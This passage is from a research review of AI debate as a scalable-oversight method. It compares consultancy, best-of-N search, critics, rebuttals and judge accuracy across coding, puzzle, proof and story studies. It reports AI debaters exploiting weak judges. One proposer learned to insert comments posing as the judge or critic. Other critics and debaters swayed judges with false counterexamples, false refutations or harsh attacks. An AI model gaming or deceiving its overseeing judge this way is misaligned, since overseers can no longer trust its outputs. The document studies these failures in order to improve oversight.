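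It is hard to say how much of the 90% this explains. The February study calls its dataset BigCodeBench+ v0.1.0, a first repaired version, while the May paper calls it BigCodeBench v0.1.2. If the experiments used the repaired version, they had fewer bad labels. Bad labels also affected every format, yet the judge approved only 30% of the supposedly wrong solutions when it saw no speeches. Labels could explain the difference only if debate showed the judge that many of these programs were valid, which would be a success for debate. The May paper also argues that critics could win by pointing to a faulty test, but doing so would have lowered the approval rate.

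Adding consultancy speeches changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave on solutions alone. Adding a dual-proposer debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Out of 100 verdicts, about 16 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points.

### What best-of-4 changed

Best-of-4 reduced this problem on ARC-AGI. Elasky and Nakasako measured its effect with a *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change in consultancy from the change in debate. The table shows the calculation for GPT-5-mini with a single proposer, with judge accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points.

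| Format | One speech | Best of four | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6 | 80.1 | +7.5 |
| Consultancy | 78.0 | 75.0 | −3.0 |
| Debate minus consultancy | −5.4 | +5.1 | +10.5 |

The measure removes anything that affects both formats equally, such as an easy batch of puzzles, but it does not show which format is better. Debate could start 20 points behind, gain 10.5 on consultancy and still be 9.5 behind. In this condition debate did move ahead, its only win among the 16. Search improved debate by 7.5 points, and the other 3.0 points of the 10.5-point relative gain came from consultancy's decline.

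For Qwen on the same puzzles, again with a single proposer, the difference was 8.8 points. The ranges that Elasky and Nakasako report imply that consultancy's decline accounted for between 2.0 and 3.0 of those points. On the coding tasks with a single proposer, consultancy did slightly better, by 1.9 points for GPT-5-mini and 2.3 for Qwen. None of the four dual-proposer comparisons showed a significant difference.

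The ARC-AGI gain for GPT-5-mini came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it approved, fell by 14.7 points. GPT-5-mini was wrong in 52% to 56% of rounds, so the lower rate should have added about 7.6 to 8.2 points to accuracy, which accounts for the whole observed gain of 7.5 points. The judge's treatment of correct solutions barely changed. This suggests that the selected speeches helped it distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, rather than making it reject more of both, which would have lost much of the gain.

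The Qwen result is harder to interpret. Both proposers were right in only 6% of its dual-proposer ARC-AGI rounds. If single proposers were right about as rarely, a judge could have become more accurate just by rejecting more solutions, whatever the speeches contained.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that argument quality varies more in debate than in consultancy, so selecting the best argument can improve quality more. They also expect search to matter more on hard problems, where debaters disagree, than on coding tasks that GPT-5-mini usually solves. This would fit the idea that Kenton and colleagues' questions were too easy. But the two datasets also differ in label quality, so comparing them can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of labelling. On the coding tasks, for example, a better argument for a valid program could lower measured accuracy if a faulty test rejected that program.

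Elasky and Nakasako see the ARC-AGI results as a speculative reason to expect reinforcement learning to help debate. Training could improve both the solutions and the speeches, whereas their search could not correct a wrong solution, only change the argument about it.

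## Searching over both sides of a debate

Elasky and Nakasako's debaters could search for better speeches but not better solutions. In a 2026 study, Arcadia Alignment searched for both and calculated which solutions would survive a weak or a strong critic.

*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes Arcadia Alignment as a team of eight in London that works closely with the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. The debate study, by Gould, Martin, Aristizabal, Marshall and Pfau, was the first output of Arcadia's scalable oversight group. Other papers cite it as Gould et al.

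### Building the tree

A debate tree with 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique has 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals in total. A weaker judge scores every branch. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the proposer and the critic, and the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model.

The instructions require the critic to argue that the solution is wrong, even if it is correct, and forbid it to concede. The proposer may not concede in its rebuttal either. Because every solution gets an objection, only the content of the objection can help the judge.

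The judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct, and its score is

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers call the average score of the selected solutions the proposer's win rate. They calculated it for three games: one where the judge sees only the solution, one that adds a critique, and one that adds a critique and a rebuttal.

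Here the judge scores each solution against real replies, whereas Khan and colleagues' search used a dummy line. This is closer to the formula from the 2018 paper, but the best of a sample of solutions replaces "some statement x" and the harshest of a sample of critiques replaces "every reply y".

Monte Carlo tree search, which Irving and colleagues used for their debates about digits, would have taken less computation than building the full tree. It mostly explores moves that look promising for the current players. Changing one player's strength would change which moves it explores, so the researchers would have to search again for each combination of strengths. With the full tree, they could vary each player's strength afterwards without writing or judging anything new.

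### The calculation from the inside out

In this method, N is the number of items in a pool, and n is how many of them a player draws before keeping the best. Rank the items from r = 1 for the lowest score to r = N for the highest. If the player draws n items at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, it ends up with the item of rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

When best-of-N draws from a finite pool, Beirami and colleagues' rule gives the probability of selecting an item as the chance that no draw ranks above it minus the chance that every draw ranks below it.

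With n = 10 and a pool of 50, best-of-n returns the top item with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. It returns one of the top five 65% of the time, and an item from the bottom half about 0.1% of the time. Best-of-10 therefore almost never returns a bad item, but it usually misses the best one. With n = 20, the probability of returning the top item rises to 33%.

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because it wants the judge's score to be low. For a best-of-n proposer facing a best-of-m critic, the calculation has three steps:

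1. For each solution, weight the critiques by the reversed formula and take the weighted average of the judge's scores. This is the solution's value against that critic.
2. Rank the solutions by these values and use the formula to find the probability that the proposer selects each one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions. The total is the proposer accuracy.

Rebuttals add a first step, which sets each critique's value to an average over its 20 rebuttals, weighted towards those that raise the judge's score.

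When m = 1, every critique gets the same weight, so Arcadia Alignment's "unoptimised" critic is an average over all 50 critiques of a solution. This average is much less noisy than a single critique.

### A small tree worked by hand

Take again the program that should return the largest number in a list. Solution A starts its running best at 0, so it fails when every number is negative. Solution B starts with the first number in the list and is correct. Suppose each has three critiques, and the judge gives these invented scores:

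| | Solution A (wrong) | Solution B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| With critique 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| With critique 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| With critique 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average over the critiques | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Best-of-2 critic | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Without a critic, the judge rates A, the incorrect solution, higher. A proposer that picks at random is right half the time and has a win rate of 80%. A best-of-2 proposer picks A with probability 1 − (1/2)², or 75%, so its win rate rises to 82.5% but its accuracy falls to 25%.

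Critique 1 of A points out that the program returns 0 for the list −3, −1. The other two are about speed and variable names, and none of the critiques of B finds a real fault. On average, the critiques lower the judge's confidence in A more, so B moves ahead. The best-of-2 proposer now has an accuracy of 75%, but its win rate is only 62.5% because even the bad critiques lower the judge's confidence in B.

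A best-of-2 critic gives weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to the three critiques, starting with the harshest. The value of A is then

(5 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.80)/9 ≈ 0.39,

and the value of B is 0.63. The gap has grown from 0.10 to more than 0.23, but B was already ahead, so proposer accuracy stays at 75%. A stronger critic improves accuracy only by changing the order of the solutions.

For the same reason, a critic can unfairly attack correct solutions without making the proposer worse. Wells and colleagues saw this when they trained models on debates about maths problems. Their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

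### Results on programs, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three datasets. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, and ARC-AGI-1 contains coloured-grid puzzles. In miniF2F-Lean, the model must prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. All three have reliable answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but did not show to the judge. They reasoned that if debate fails on these tasks, it will almost certainly fail where answers are harder to check.

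They chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. Selecting among 50 solutions can't improve accuracy on a question if all of them are wrong or all are right. Some datasets contain few questions that newer models get right only some of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists ARC-AGI among the datasets its models had already mastered.

Selecting against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate in every case, but it lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench. As in the small tree, the solutions the judge rated highest were wrong more often than Sonnet 4.6's usual solutions. On ARC-AGI-1, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selecting with a weak judge can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the kind of problem.

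Adding critiques reduced judge exploitation on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F-Lean, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. On some datasets, accuracy began to level off or fall at the highest values of n, which the researchers read as a possible early sign that the proposer was exploiting the judge despite the critic.

Rebuttals raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F-Lean, where the win rate rose more than before. One of the study's main claims is that deeper debates resist judge exploitation better, but this is based on only three datasets, and the Lean result is an exception.

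The researchers do not explain the exception, but their instructions suggest a possible cause. A critic of a Lean proof may object that a lemma, a previously proved result, does not exist in Lean's mathematical library. The proposer then replies with what it says is the lemma's correct name and form. A judge that must answer in one word and can't check the library has little basis for deciding except who spoke last. When the dispute is about a program's output for a particular input, the judge can at least follow the program's steps. Wells and colleagues attributed part of their critic's success at misleading the judge to speaking last, an advantage the proposer has when a debate ends with a rebuttal.

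Other experiments also give mixed results for rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing them made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, trained debaters on maths problems. Rebuttals gave no advantage with the standard judge, but they helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words. With rebuttals, models trained against the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as models trained against the standard judge with critiques alone.

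This pattern makes sense if a rebuttal replaces reasoning that the judge can't do. That explanation fits the gains on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, where the judge also had no room to reason, but it doesn't fit miniF2F-Lean, where the judge had the same limitation. A weak judge may need rebuttals more, but they can also mislead it more easily.

Arcadia Alignment repeated the experiments with two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B, and found that adding rounds had the same general effects. They also tested 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only some of the time. The trends held, and rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI-1 than on the original questions. The findings therefore don't seem to depend on one judge or on the difficulty range of the original questions.

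### More thinking instead of more debate

A debate contains more text than a solution alone, and language models often do better when they can write more before answering. To test whether the extra text explained the gains, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions with no critic but with extra thinking. They set the thinking budget to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined.

Extra thinking raised proposer accuracy on all three datasets, but selecting against the judge still led to exploitation on two of them. Debate gave higher accuracy than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but not on miniF2F-Lean, where extra thinking was better. The researchers suggest that writing a proof depends more on a long, uninterrupted chain of reasoning.

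This control matches the length of one debate, but not the compute used by the whole search. The judge scored each solution once without a critic, 50 times in the game with critiques (using a different critique each time), and 1,000 times in the game with rebuttals. The control therefore shows that one debate's worth of extra text was not enough on its own for the proposer. It can't show that debate is the best use of all that compute, some of which could have gone to writing hundreds more solutions or checking each one in another way.

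*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, giving every format the same selection budget. Agents take turns showing parts of a picture to a judge, as in the 2018 digit debates. The agents are quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of their options. Shrinking that fraction increases the optimisation pressure, much as raising n does.

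Arcadia Alignment also tried giving the extra thinking to the judge. On LiveCodeBench, they let Qwen3.6-35B reason before each verdict, took eight verdicts per transcript and used the share that favoured the proposer as the score. This mainly raised accuracy in the game with no critic. Adding critiques and rebuttals still helped more than the judge's own reasoning, which suggests that the stronger model's arguments contained something the judge could not work out alone.

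The comparison somewhat favours debate. Eight verdicts allow only nine possible scores, so many of the 50 solutions must tie when there is no critic. Averaging over many critiques breaks most of these ties.

### Making the critic stronger

Arcadia Alignment could imitate self-play, in which both players improve together, by raising both n and m, since a higher m makes the critic select harsher critiques. On all three datasets, replacing an unoptimised critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed proposer accuracy. Optimising the rebuttals also made almost no difference, and the gains came from including the critique and rebuttal rounds.

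The researchers calculated accuracy on LiveCodeBench for every combination of n and m. Without rebuttals, a stronger critic had a noisy or slightly negative effect. With rebuttals, it seemed to help when the proposer was also strong. To test this, they used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly sampling from the existing data. They resampled the questions, then the solutions to each question, then the critiques of each solution, and compared the optimised and unoptimised critics on the same samples. The 95% confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the gain was real.

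A small benefit would have been hard to detect with this design. When the proposer considers few solutions, even a perfect critic can do little. For a question the proposer solves 30% of the time, perfect scoring would raise accuracy to 51% with best-of-2 and 97% with best-of-10. A critic with a small m rarely changes the order of the solutions, so its effect must be small. A critic with a large m could have a bigger effect, but the result would depend on a few extreme critiques and the estimates would be noisier.

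The effect also varied between questions, which the averages don't show. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions and clearly hurt on one. The researchers linked the difference to whether the critic could compute an input that made the program fail.

Arcadia Alignment conclude that their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. On two of the three datasets, the proposer was close to perfect accuracy once the debate included rebuttals, which left little for a better critic to improve. They suspect that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit the unoptimised debate, and that reaching that point would require harder questions or much more selection.

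Results from real training give some support to this suspicion. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. When the critic was trained together with the proposer, debate prevented much of the judge exploitation. The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that training the two together is essential.

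A frozen critic can be good enough for search but still fail in training, because training can put much more pressure on it. By the formula given earlier, best-of-20 sampling produces a divergence of at most about 2 from the proposer's original behaviour. Training can move the proposer much further, to solutions that the frozen critic handles badly. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models and tasks, and the frozen-critic runs were only preliminary. Still, it suggests that the null result from search shouldn't be taken as evidence that the critic could stay frozen during training.

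### Averaging critiques or choosing the harshest

In a short follow-up analysis posted in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's study, a researcher noted that extra critiques can improve a solution's score in two ways. Averaging them shows more reliably how well the solution stands up to an ordinary critic, while choosing the harshest gives an estimate of how well it stands up to a strong one. The study's main results mixed these effects, because even the unoptimised critic was an average over the whole pool.

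The follow-up compared averaging with choosing the harshest critique, using the same number of critiques for each. Averaging had a large effect. Choosing the harshest critique added little beyond that, except on LiveCodeBench in debates with rebuttals.

Averaging a solution's score over several critiques makes the judge's slight preference for correct solutions easier to detect, even if the critic gets no better at finding flaws. As a hypothetical example, suppose that, after a critique, correct solutions score 0.1 higher than wrong ones on average, but that each solution's score varies from critique to critique with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the variation is normally distributed and each solution gets one critique, a correct solution outscores a wrong one 64% of the time. Averaging over ten critiques per solution raises this to 87%, and averaging over fifty raises it to 99%.

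Choosing the harshest critique can undo this advantage, because a false critique can convince the judge. In the small tree, suppose the three critiques of the correct program B leave it with scores of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. The first falsely claims that B fails on long lists and convinces the judge, who sees through the other two. B's average score is 0.65, which still beats A's. But if the critic always picks the harshest critique, B scores 0.05 and A scores 0.10, so the wrong program wins even though only one of the three critiques fooled the judge.

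A rebuttal might explain why LiveCodeBench was the exception. If the proposer can show that B works on long lists, the bluff becomes much less persuasive, but no honest rebuttal can change what A returns for −3, −1. The harshest critiques that remain would then more often be sound, so searching for them would help. Debate is supposed to work this way, but the evidence here is thin because it comes from ten questions, and the same effect in the main analysis was too small to distinguish from noise.

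The follow-up describes the strength of averaging as surprising. Recent work had found that simple majority voting did as well as more elaborate ways of combining a model's answers, but here debate-like aggregation did better by about 20 percentage points. The follow-up suggests there may be a continuum between methods that combine many opinions and methods that set two sides against each other. On this view, much of the apparent benefit of debate may come from asking a judge the same question many times, with different objections each time.

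If so, a training run that shows the judge only one critique of each solution would lose most of the benefit of averaging. The training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* averages eight verdicts on each transcript, but this only reduces the judge's own inconsistency. If the critic happens to write a weak critique of a wrong solution, all eight verdicts will be based on it.

### Cost, noise and what the search leaves out

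The LiveCodeBench averages come from only ten questions, so raising accuracy on one of them from zero to 100% would raise the average by ten points. More selection also makes each question's result less certain. Best-of-10 weights the pool of solutions so unevenly that its result is about as noisy as a plain average over nine or ten solutions, and for best-of-20 the equivalent number is about five. A few lucky or unlucky solutions can therefore have a large effect on the right-hand end of the curves, where judge exploitation would appear. The researchers also did not test how much their results depend on the wording of the debaters' instructions.

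Larger pools would reduce this noise, but calls to Sonnet 4.6 already cost $500 per question, or roughly $14,000 for 28 questions. The judge added only about $3 per question. Each new round multiplies the number of branches, so the method is practical only for short debates. If the critic answered each of the 50,000 rebuttals 20 times, it would write another million speeches, and a single question would cost about $10,000 at the same price per call.

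Running the debaters without private reasoning could also have weakened the test of critic optimisation, because choosing among 50 hasty critiques doesn't make up for the critic being unable to work through several inputs privately first. Repeating the search with critics that can reason privately would take more compute, but it could produce a different result.

The judge also gave its main scores without reasoning, whereas a judge used in training would normally reason before deciding. This is probably a smaller problem than the debaters' lack of reasoning, because a reasoning judge gave broadly the same results on LiveCodeBench. However, the researchers did not repeat that test on the other two datasets.

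A search of this kind also treats each question separately. If a proposer writes a phrase that fools the judge on one programming problem, best-of-n may select it there, but the phrase becomes no more likely on the next problem. In reinforcement learning, updates carry over between problems, so a trick that works everywhere can spread. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge this limitation of their method and plan to compare it with full training runs. The baseline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which trained a model against the judge with no critic, shows how far a trick can spread. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

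## Whether search found refutations or only more persuasive speeches

Search can raise a debater's win rate, and even the judge's accuracy, without producing a single refutation. In the lighthouse debate, a speech that adds a second genuine line about the smugglers' boat gives the judge a better reason to pick the right answer, but leaves the claim about the oil unanswered. If search does find a refutation, the debater should name a specific defect in the opponent's argument that proves real when checked. The judge should change its verdict because of that defect, and should not do so for an equally confident speech without one. The gain should also shrink if the rules stop the debaters from answering each other. A gain from quoting more evidence for one's own answer need not shrink, because that doesn't require an opponent.

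The judge may not believe a refutation even if the debater writes it and the scorer selects it. Most studies describe only the selected speeches, so readers can't tell whether the debater never wrote a refutation or the scorer discarded it. In Arcadia Alignment's search, the scorer was also the judge, so a refutation that the judge disbelieved would rarely have been selected either.

### A false number that won a debate

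The most direct evidence that search finds refutations comes from the five LiveCodeBench questions on which a stronger critic helped in Arcadia Alignment's study. For one of them, arc185_d, the researchers published two critiques of the same incorrect program.

The question describes a tree with N arms of length M that meet at a central vertex. A walker starts at the centre, moves to a random neighbouring vertex at each step and paints every vertex it reaches. The program must output the expected number of steps to paint the whole tree. The proposer guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1), and its notes show that it checked the guess only against the sample answer, 20 for N = 2 and M = 2.

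The correct formula is

M²(1 + 2N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))).

The walker needs M² steps on average to get from the centre to the tip of an arm, and another M² to get back. Once it has finished k arms, the next tip it reaches is new with probability (N − k)/N. Adding up the expected trips gives the formula. If the tree has only one arm, the sum in the inner brackets is empty and the answer is M². The proposer's formula gives the same answer in that case and on the sample, so the error is easy to miss.

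In the weaker critique, the critic tried single arms of length 1, 2 and 3, where it could never have found a mistake. It also tried two arms of length 1, calculated an answer of 6, and concluded that the program had matched by accident again. It ended by predicting that the program's answer of 48 for three arms of length 2 was wrong. The prediction was correct, since the right answer is 40, but the critic had no calculation to support it. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59.

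The stronger critique also used two arms of length 1. The program gives 2 × 1 × (2 + 2 − 1) = 6, and the critic said the right answer was 4. The judge's score fell to 0.0.

The correct answer is 5. The first step paints one of the two leaves. The walker then steps back to the centre and out again, and half the time it returns to the painted leaf. The expected number of further steps, E, therefore satisfies E = 2 + E/2, so E = 4 and the total is 5. The critic had added 1 + 2 + 1 for the first step, the return to the centre and the move to the other leaf, but the correct terms are 1 + 1 + 3.

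The critic found a real defect, an input on which the program fails, so the judge was right to reject the program. It is much less clear that the judge rejected it because of the defect. The judge answered in one word without reasoning, and working through the case would have shown it that the critic's number was wrong too. A specific input with two conflicting numbers seems to have persuaded the judge. A correct program would have output 5, and the same faulty arithmetic would have given the judge the same apparent reason to reject it.

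Search can still help a judge that is this easy to convince, as long as the critic produces convincing counterexamples more often against wrong programs than against correct ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that they appear in 30% of critiques of wrong programs and 5% of critiques of correct ones. A best-of-10 critic would then present one against 97% of wrong programs and 40% of correct ones, widening the gap from 25 percentage points to 57. With best-of-50, the figures are nearly 100% and 92%, and the gap shrinks to about 8 points. Accuracy could therefore rise on five questions even if some of the winning counterexamples were false.

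In a rebuttal, the proposer of a correct program could expose the false 4 by showing why the answer is 5. The proposer here could also have corrected the 4, but its program would still have printed 6.

### A real flaw without a failing input

On abc374_e, the question where a stronger critic hurt accuracy, even the best-of-10 critic could not make the program fail, although it diagnosed the flaw correctly. The program calculates how much a factory can produce on a fixed budget when each stage can use two kinds of machine. It finds the cheapest mix of machines for a required output by ternary search, which repeatedly discards about a third of the options. This is reliable only if the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. As the critic pointed out, the cost can go up and down several times because the factory must buy whole machines.

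In one of the two inputs the critic tried, the required output was 6, and there were two machines, one that makes 2 units and costs 3 and another that makes 3 units and costs 4. The function gets this case right because there are few enough options for it to check them all.

Doubling the required output to 12 would have been enough. With 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the larger machines, the total costs are then 18, 19, 17, 18 and 16. The function first compares 19 with 18 and discards the option with no larger machines. It then compares 17 with 18 and discards the option with four, which is the cheapest. It returns 17, so with a budget of 16 the program reports a maximum output of 11 when 12 is possible.

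An input very close to the critic's own example would therefore have made the program fail. But the critic miscalculated some of the costs in both examples it tried, so it might have missed the failure even with the right input. An expert could accept the objection to ternary search without a failing input, but a weaker judge probably needs one. If none of the critiques contains a failing input, choosing the harshest one selects for something other than refutation, and a harsh critique of a correct program may sound just as persuasive.

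Arcadia Alignment chose both transcripts to illustrate their explanation, so the transcripts don't show how often search finds a real counterexample. The full tree could show this, because it contains every critique, including those that selection would discard. The programs are short, so someone could extract each input that a critic proposed, run the program on it and compare the output with that of a correct solution. This would show how many critiques contain a real failing input, and how often the judge preferred a critique without one.

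### Quotations as evidence

Critics have no such test in debates about stories, where the closest equivalent to a failing input is a line that contradicts the opponent. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly genuine, while weaker debaters invented more of theirs. They counted a quotation as invented if it was longer than seven words and had no overlap with the story. Within each underlying model, verified quotations rose with best-of-N and revision.

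This suggests that search made the speeches more informative as well as more polished, although a verified quotation can still mislead, as the line about the hissing oil does. The scorer also had instructions to trust only verified quotations, so it would have favoured speeches with them whether or not those speeches answered the opponent.

Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed by running debates in which GPT-4-Turbo, with best-of-16, could use only quotations, only its own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers attribute this to free text making it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to lie.

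A debater limited to quotations can still refute a claim, for example by quoting the line about the four full cans, but it can't explain that its opponent's quotation comes from the wrong night. Removing such explanations hurt the dishonest side more than the honest one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been deciding many debates. The model judge therefore seems to have gained more from seeing the text than from the debaters' discussion of it. The pattern was the same in consultancy, where there is no opponent to refute.

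The human judges gave a similar account of how they judged. Sixteen of the 21 answered a questionnaire partway through the project, and 81% of those said they relied mostly on quotations.

### Decisive lines left in the story

Human judges in the final test gave 161 wrong verdicts, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. For each error, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded what had contributed to it. An error could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

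| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debates |
|---|---|
| The correct side chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The correct side did not answer its opponent adequately | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the answer | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The answer needed large inferences beyond the text | 14% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% |

In many of the debates with poor quotations, the story contained a line that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. The debater had read the whole story but never used the line. Debaters also often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of bringing new evidence. These debaters used best-of-16, so search had not fixed either problem.

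When the decisive line is missing from a finished debate, it is hard to tell whether the debater never wrote it or the scorer rejected it. Over three rounds, the scorer chose from 48 candidate speeches for each side. If the line appeared independently in 5% of them, at least one candidate would have contained it in 91% of debates. A missing line was therefore either quite rare among the candidates or available and passed over. The scorer could have passed over it in the first round because each candidate faced only the dummy line, so a quotation that disproved the opponent's case had nothing to disprove.

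The sample also contains only the judges' mistakes. The percentages imply about 60 wrong verdicts in debates, so the 26% with no adequate answer to the opponent amounts to about 15 verdicts. Nobody classified the much larger number of correct verdicts. Refutations may have decided many of those. A quarter of them may also have lacked an adequate answer, in which case failing to answer the opponent would not explain the mistakes.

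The errors in consultancy are better evidence that an opponent helps. In 74% of them, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted lines that seemed to support their answer and avoided others. An opponent can supply the missing lines, but may not need to hear the other side's speech first.

### Taking away the replies

To test whether search found refutations or only more persuasive speeches, several experiments have removed the debaters' chance to respond. Khan and colleagues ran debates of one to six rounds on 400 questions. Both sides write at once in the first round, so a one-round debate contains no replies. Even so, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed roughly steady in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round.

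The researchers infer that the wrong side becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. But their scorer gave lower probabilities to speeches for the wrong answer in later rounds, which suggests the opposite. Both could be true if the later rounds mostly made the model more certain of verdicts it would have reached anyway.

Khan and colleagues tested different numbers of rounds only with model judges, and people may use replies differently. None of the 16 people who answered the questionnaire said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

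*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were 77% accurate with debate and 75% accurate with two consultants who never saw each other's speeches. Even this small difference may not come from the debaters' replies to each other, because the researchers trained the debaters and the consultants separately. Varying only the length of the debate is a cleaner test of whether replies help, and judges were just as accurate after one turn as after two.

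Either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other, or their refutations did not help the judge. One published debate, about why a family is travelling through space, favours the first explanation. In the second turn, each debater accuses the other of misinterpreting a quotation. One insists that a character called Reba was talking about having children, not about establishing a community. This reply has the form of a refutation but is plainly false, because in the quotation, which appears in the transcript, Reba expects "a good-sized community".

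As these debaters improved, they quoted more, with 96% more quoted words in their speeches after training. Their win rates with the judge they had trained against had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, and the fully trained consultants took 98% of the quoted text in their second speech from their first. The debaters seem to have learned to bring evidence that any judge could use. But Arnesen and colleagues built them from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so a lack of good refutations may partly reflect a lack of ability.

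On code and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, full debates and debates without rebuttals led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time in the pairings that benefited from debate. This looks like the result from the story debates, but it differs because the critic writes its opening only after reading the proposer's solution. A debate without rebuttals therefore still contains a reply, whereas removing the later rounds of a story debate removes every reply.

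The paper also tested the coding tasks without a critic, using two consultants who each wrote and defended their own program. With the stronger of two pairs of models, the judge did not do significantly better than with one consultant, and with the weaker pair it did significantly worse. In the story experiments, a second consultant had recovered most of debate's advantage, but there it supplied quotations for the other answer. A second program and its defence don't show where the first program fails. The critique therefore seems to matter on code because it responds to the solution, as one would expect if it contains refutations.

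These debaters did not use best-of-N, so the paper can show that refutations help without showing that search finds them.

### Refutations that the judge does not use

A refutation can reach the judge and still have no effect. In the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues examined, the losing side had often identified the flaw, but the judge failed to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied this more systematically by reviewing samples of correct verdicts and recording how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of repeating the debaters. The table compares these rates with the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

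| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

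In the three pairings that gained, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct solutions stayed about the same. A critic that only made the judge more suspicious would have led it to reject more correct solutions too. The reviewers also found specific objections in these transcripts, such as an input that made a program fail or a puzzle grid that the proposed rule did not fit.

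In the two pairings that did not gain, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a careful judge could have learned little from them. Because both problems occurred together and there were only five pairings, the data can't show which mattered more.

Telling a judge to check more doesn't always help. The original instructions for the first pairing in the table required the judge to construct its own test of each solution and to distrust the proposer's defence. In some debates where the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, the judge invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overruled them. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, almost entirely because the judge became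 more accurate in consultancy. So about half of debate's original advantage came from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy.

Critics in this study could also agree with the proposer, and when they erred, they had usually approved a wrong solution. In one math trial, the critic said that the proposer's derivation was sound and its arithmetic verified, although the answer of 300 was wrong, so the judge had no refutation from the critic to consider.

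An October 2026 comparison of human and model judges gives further evidence that the judge can be the weak point. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, without hidden text or best-of-N sampling. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a consultant instead of a debate, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

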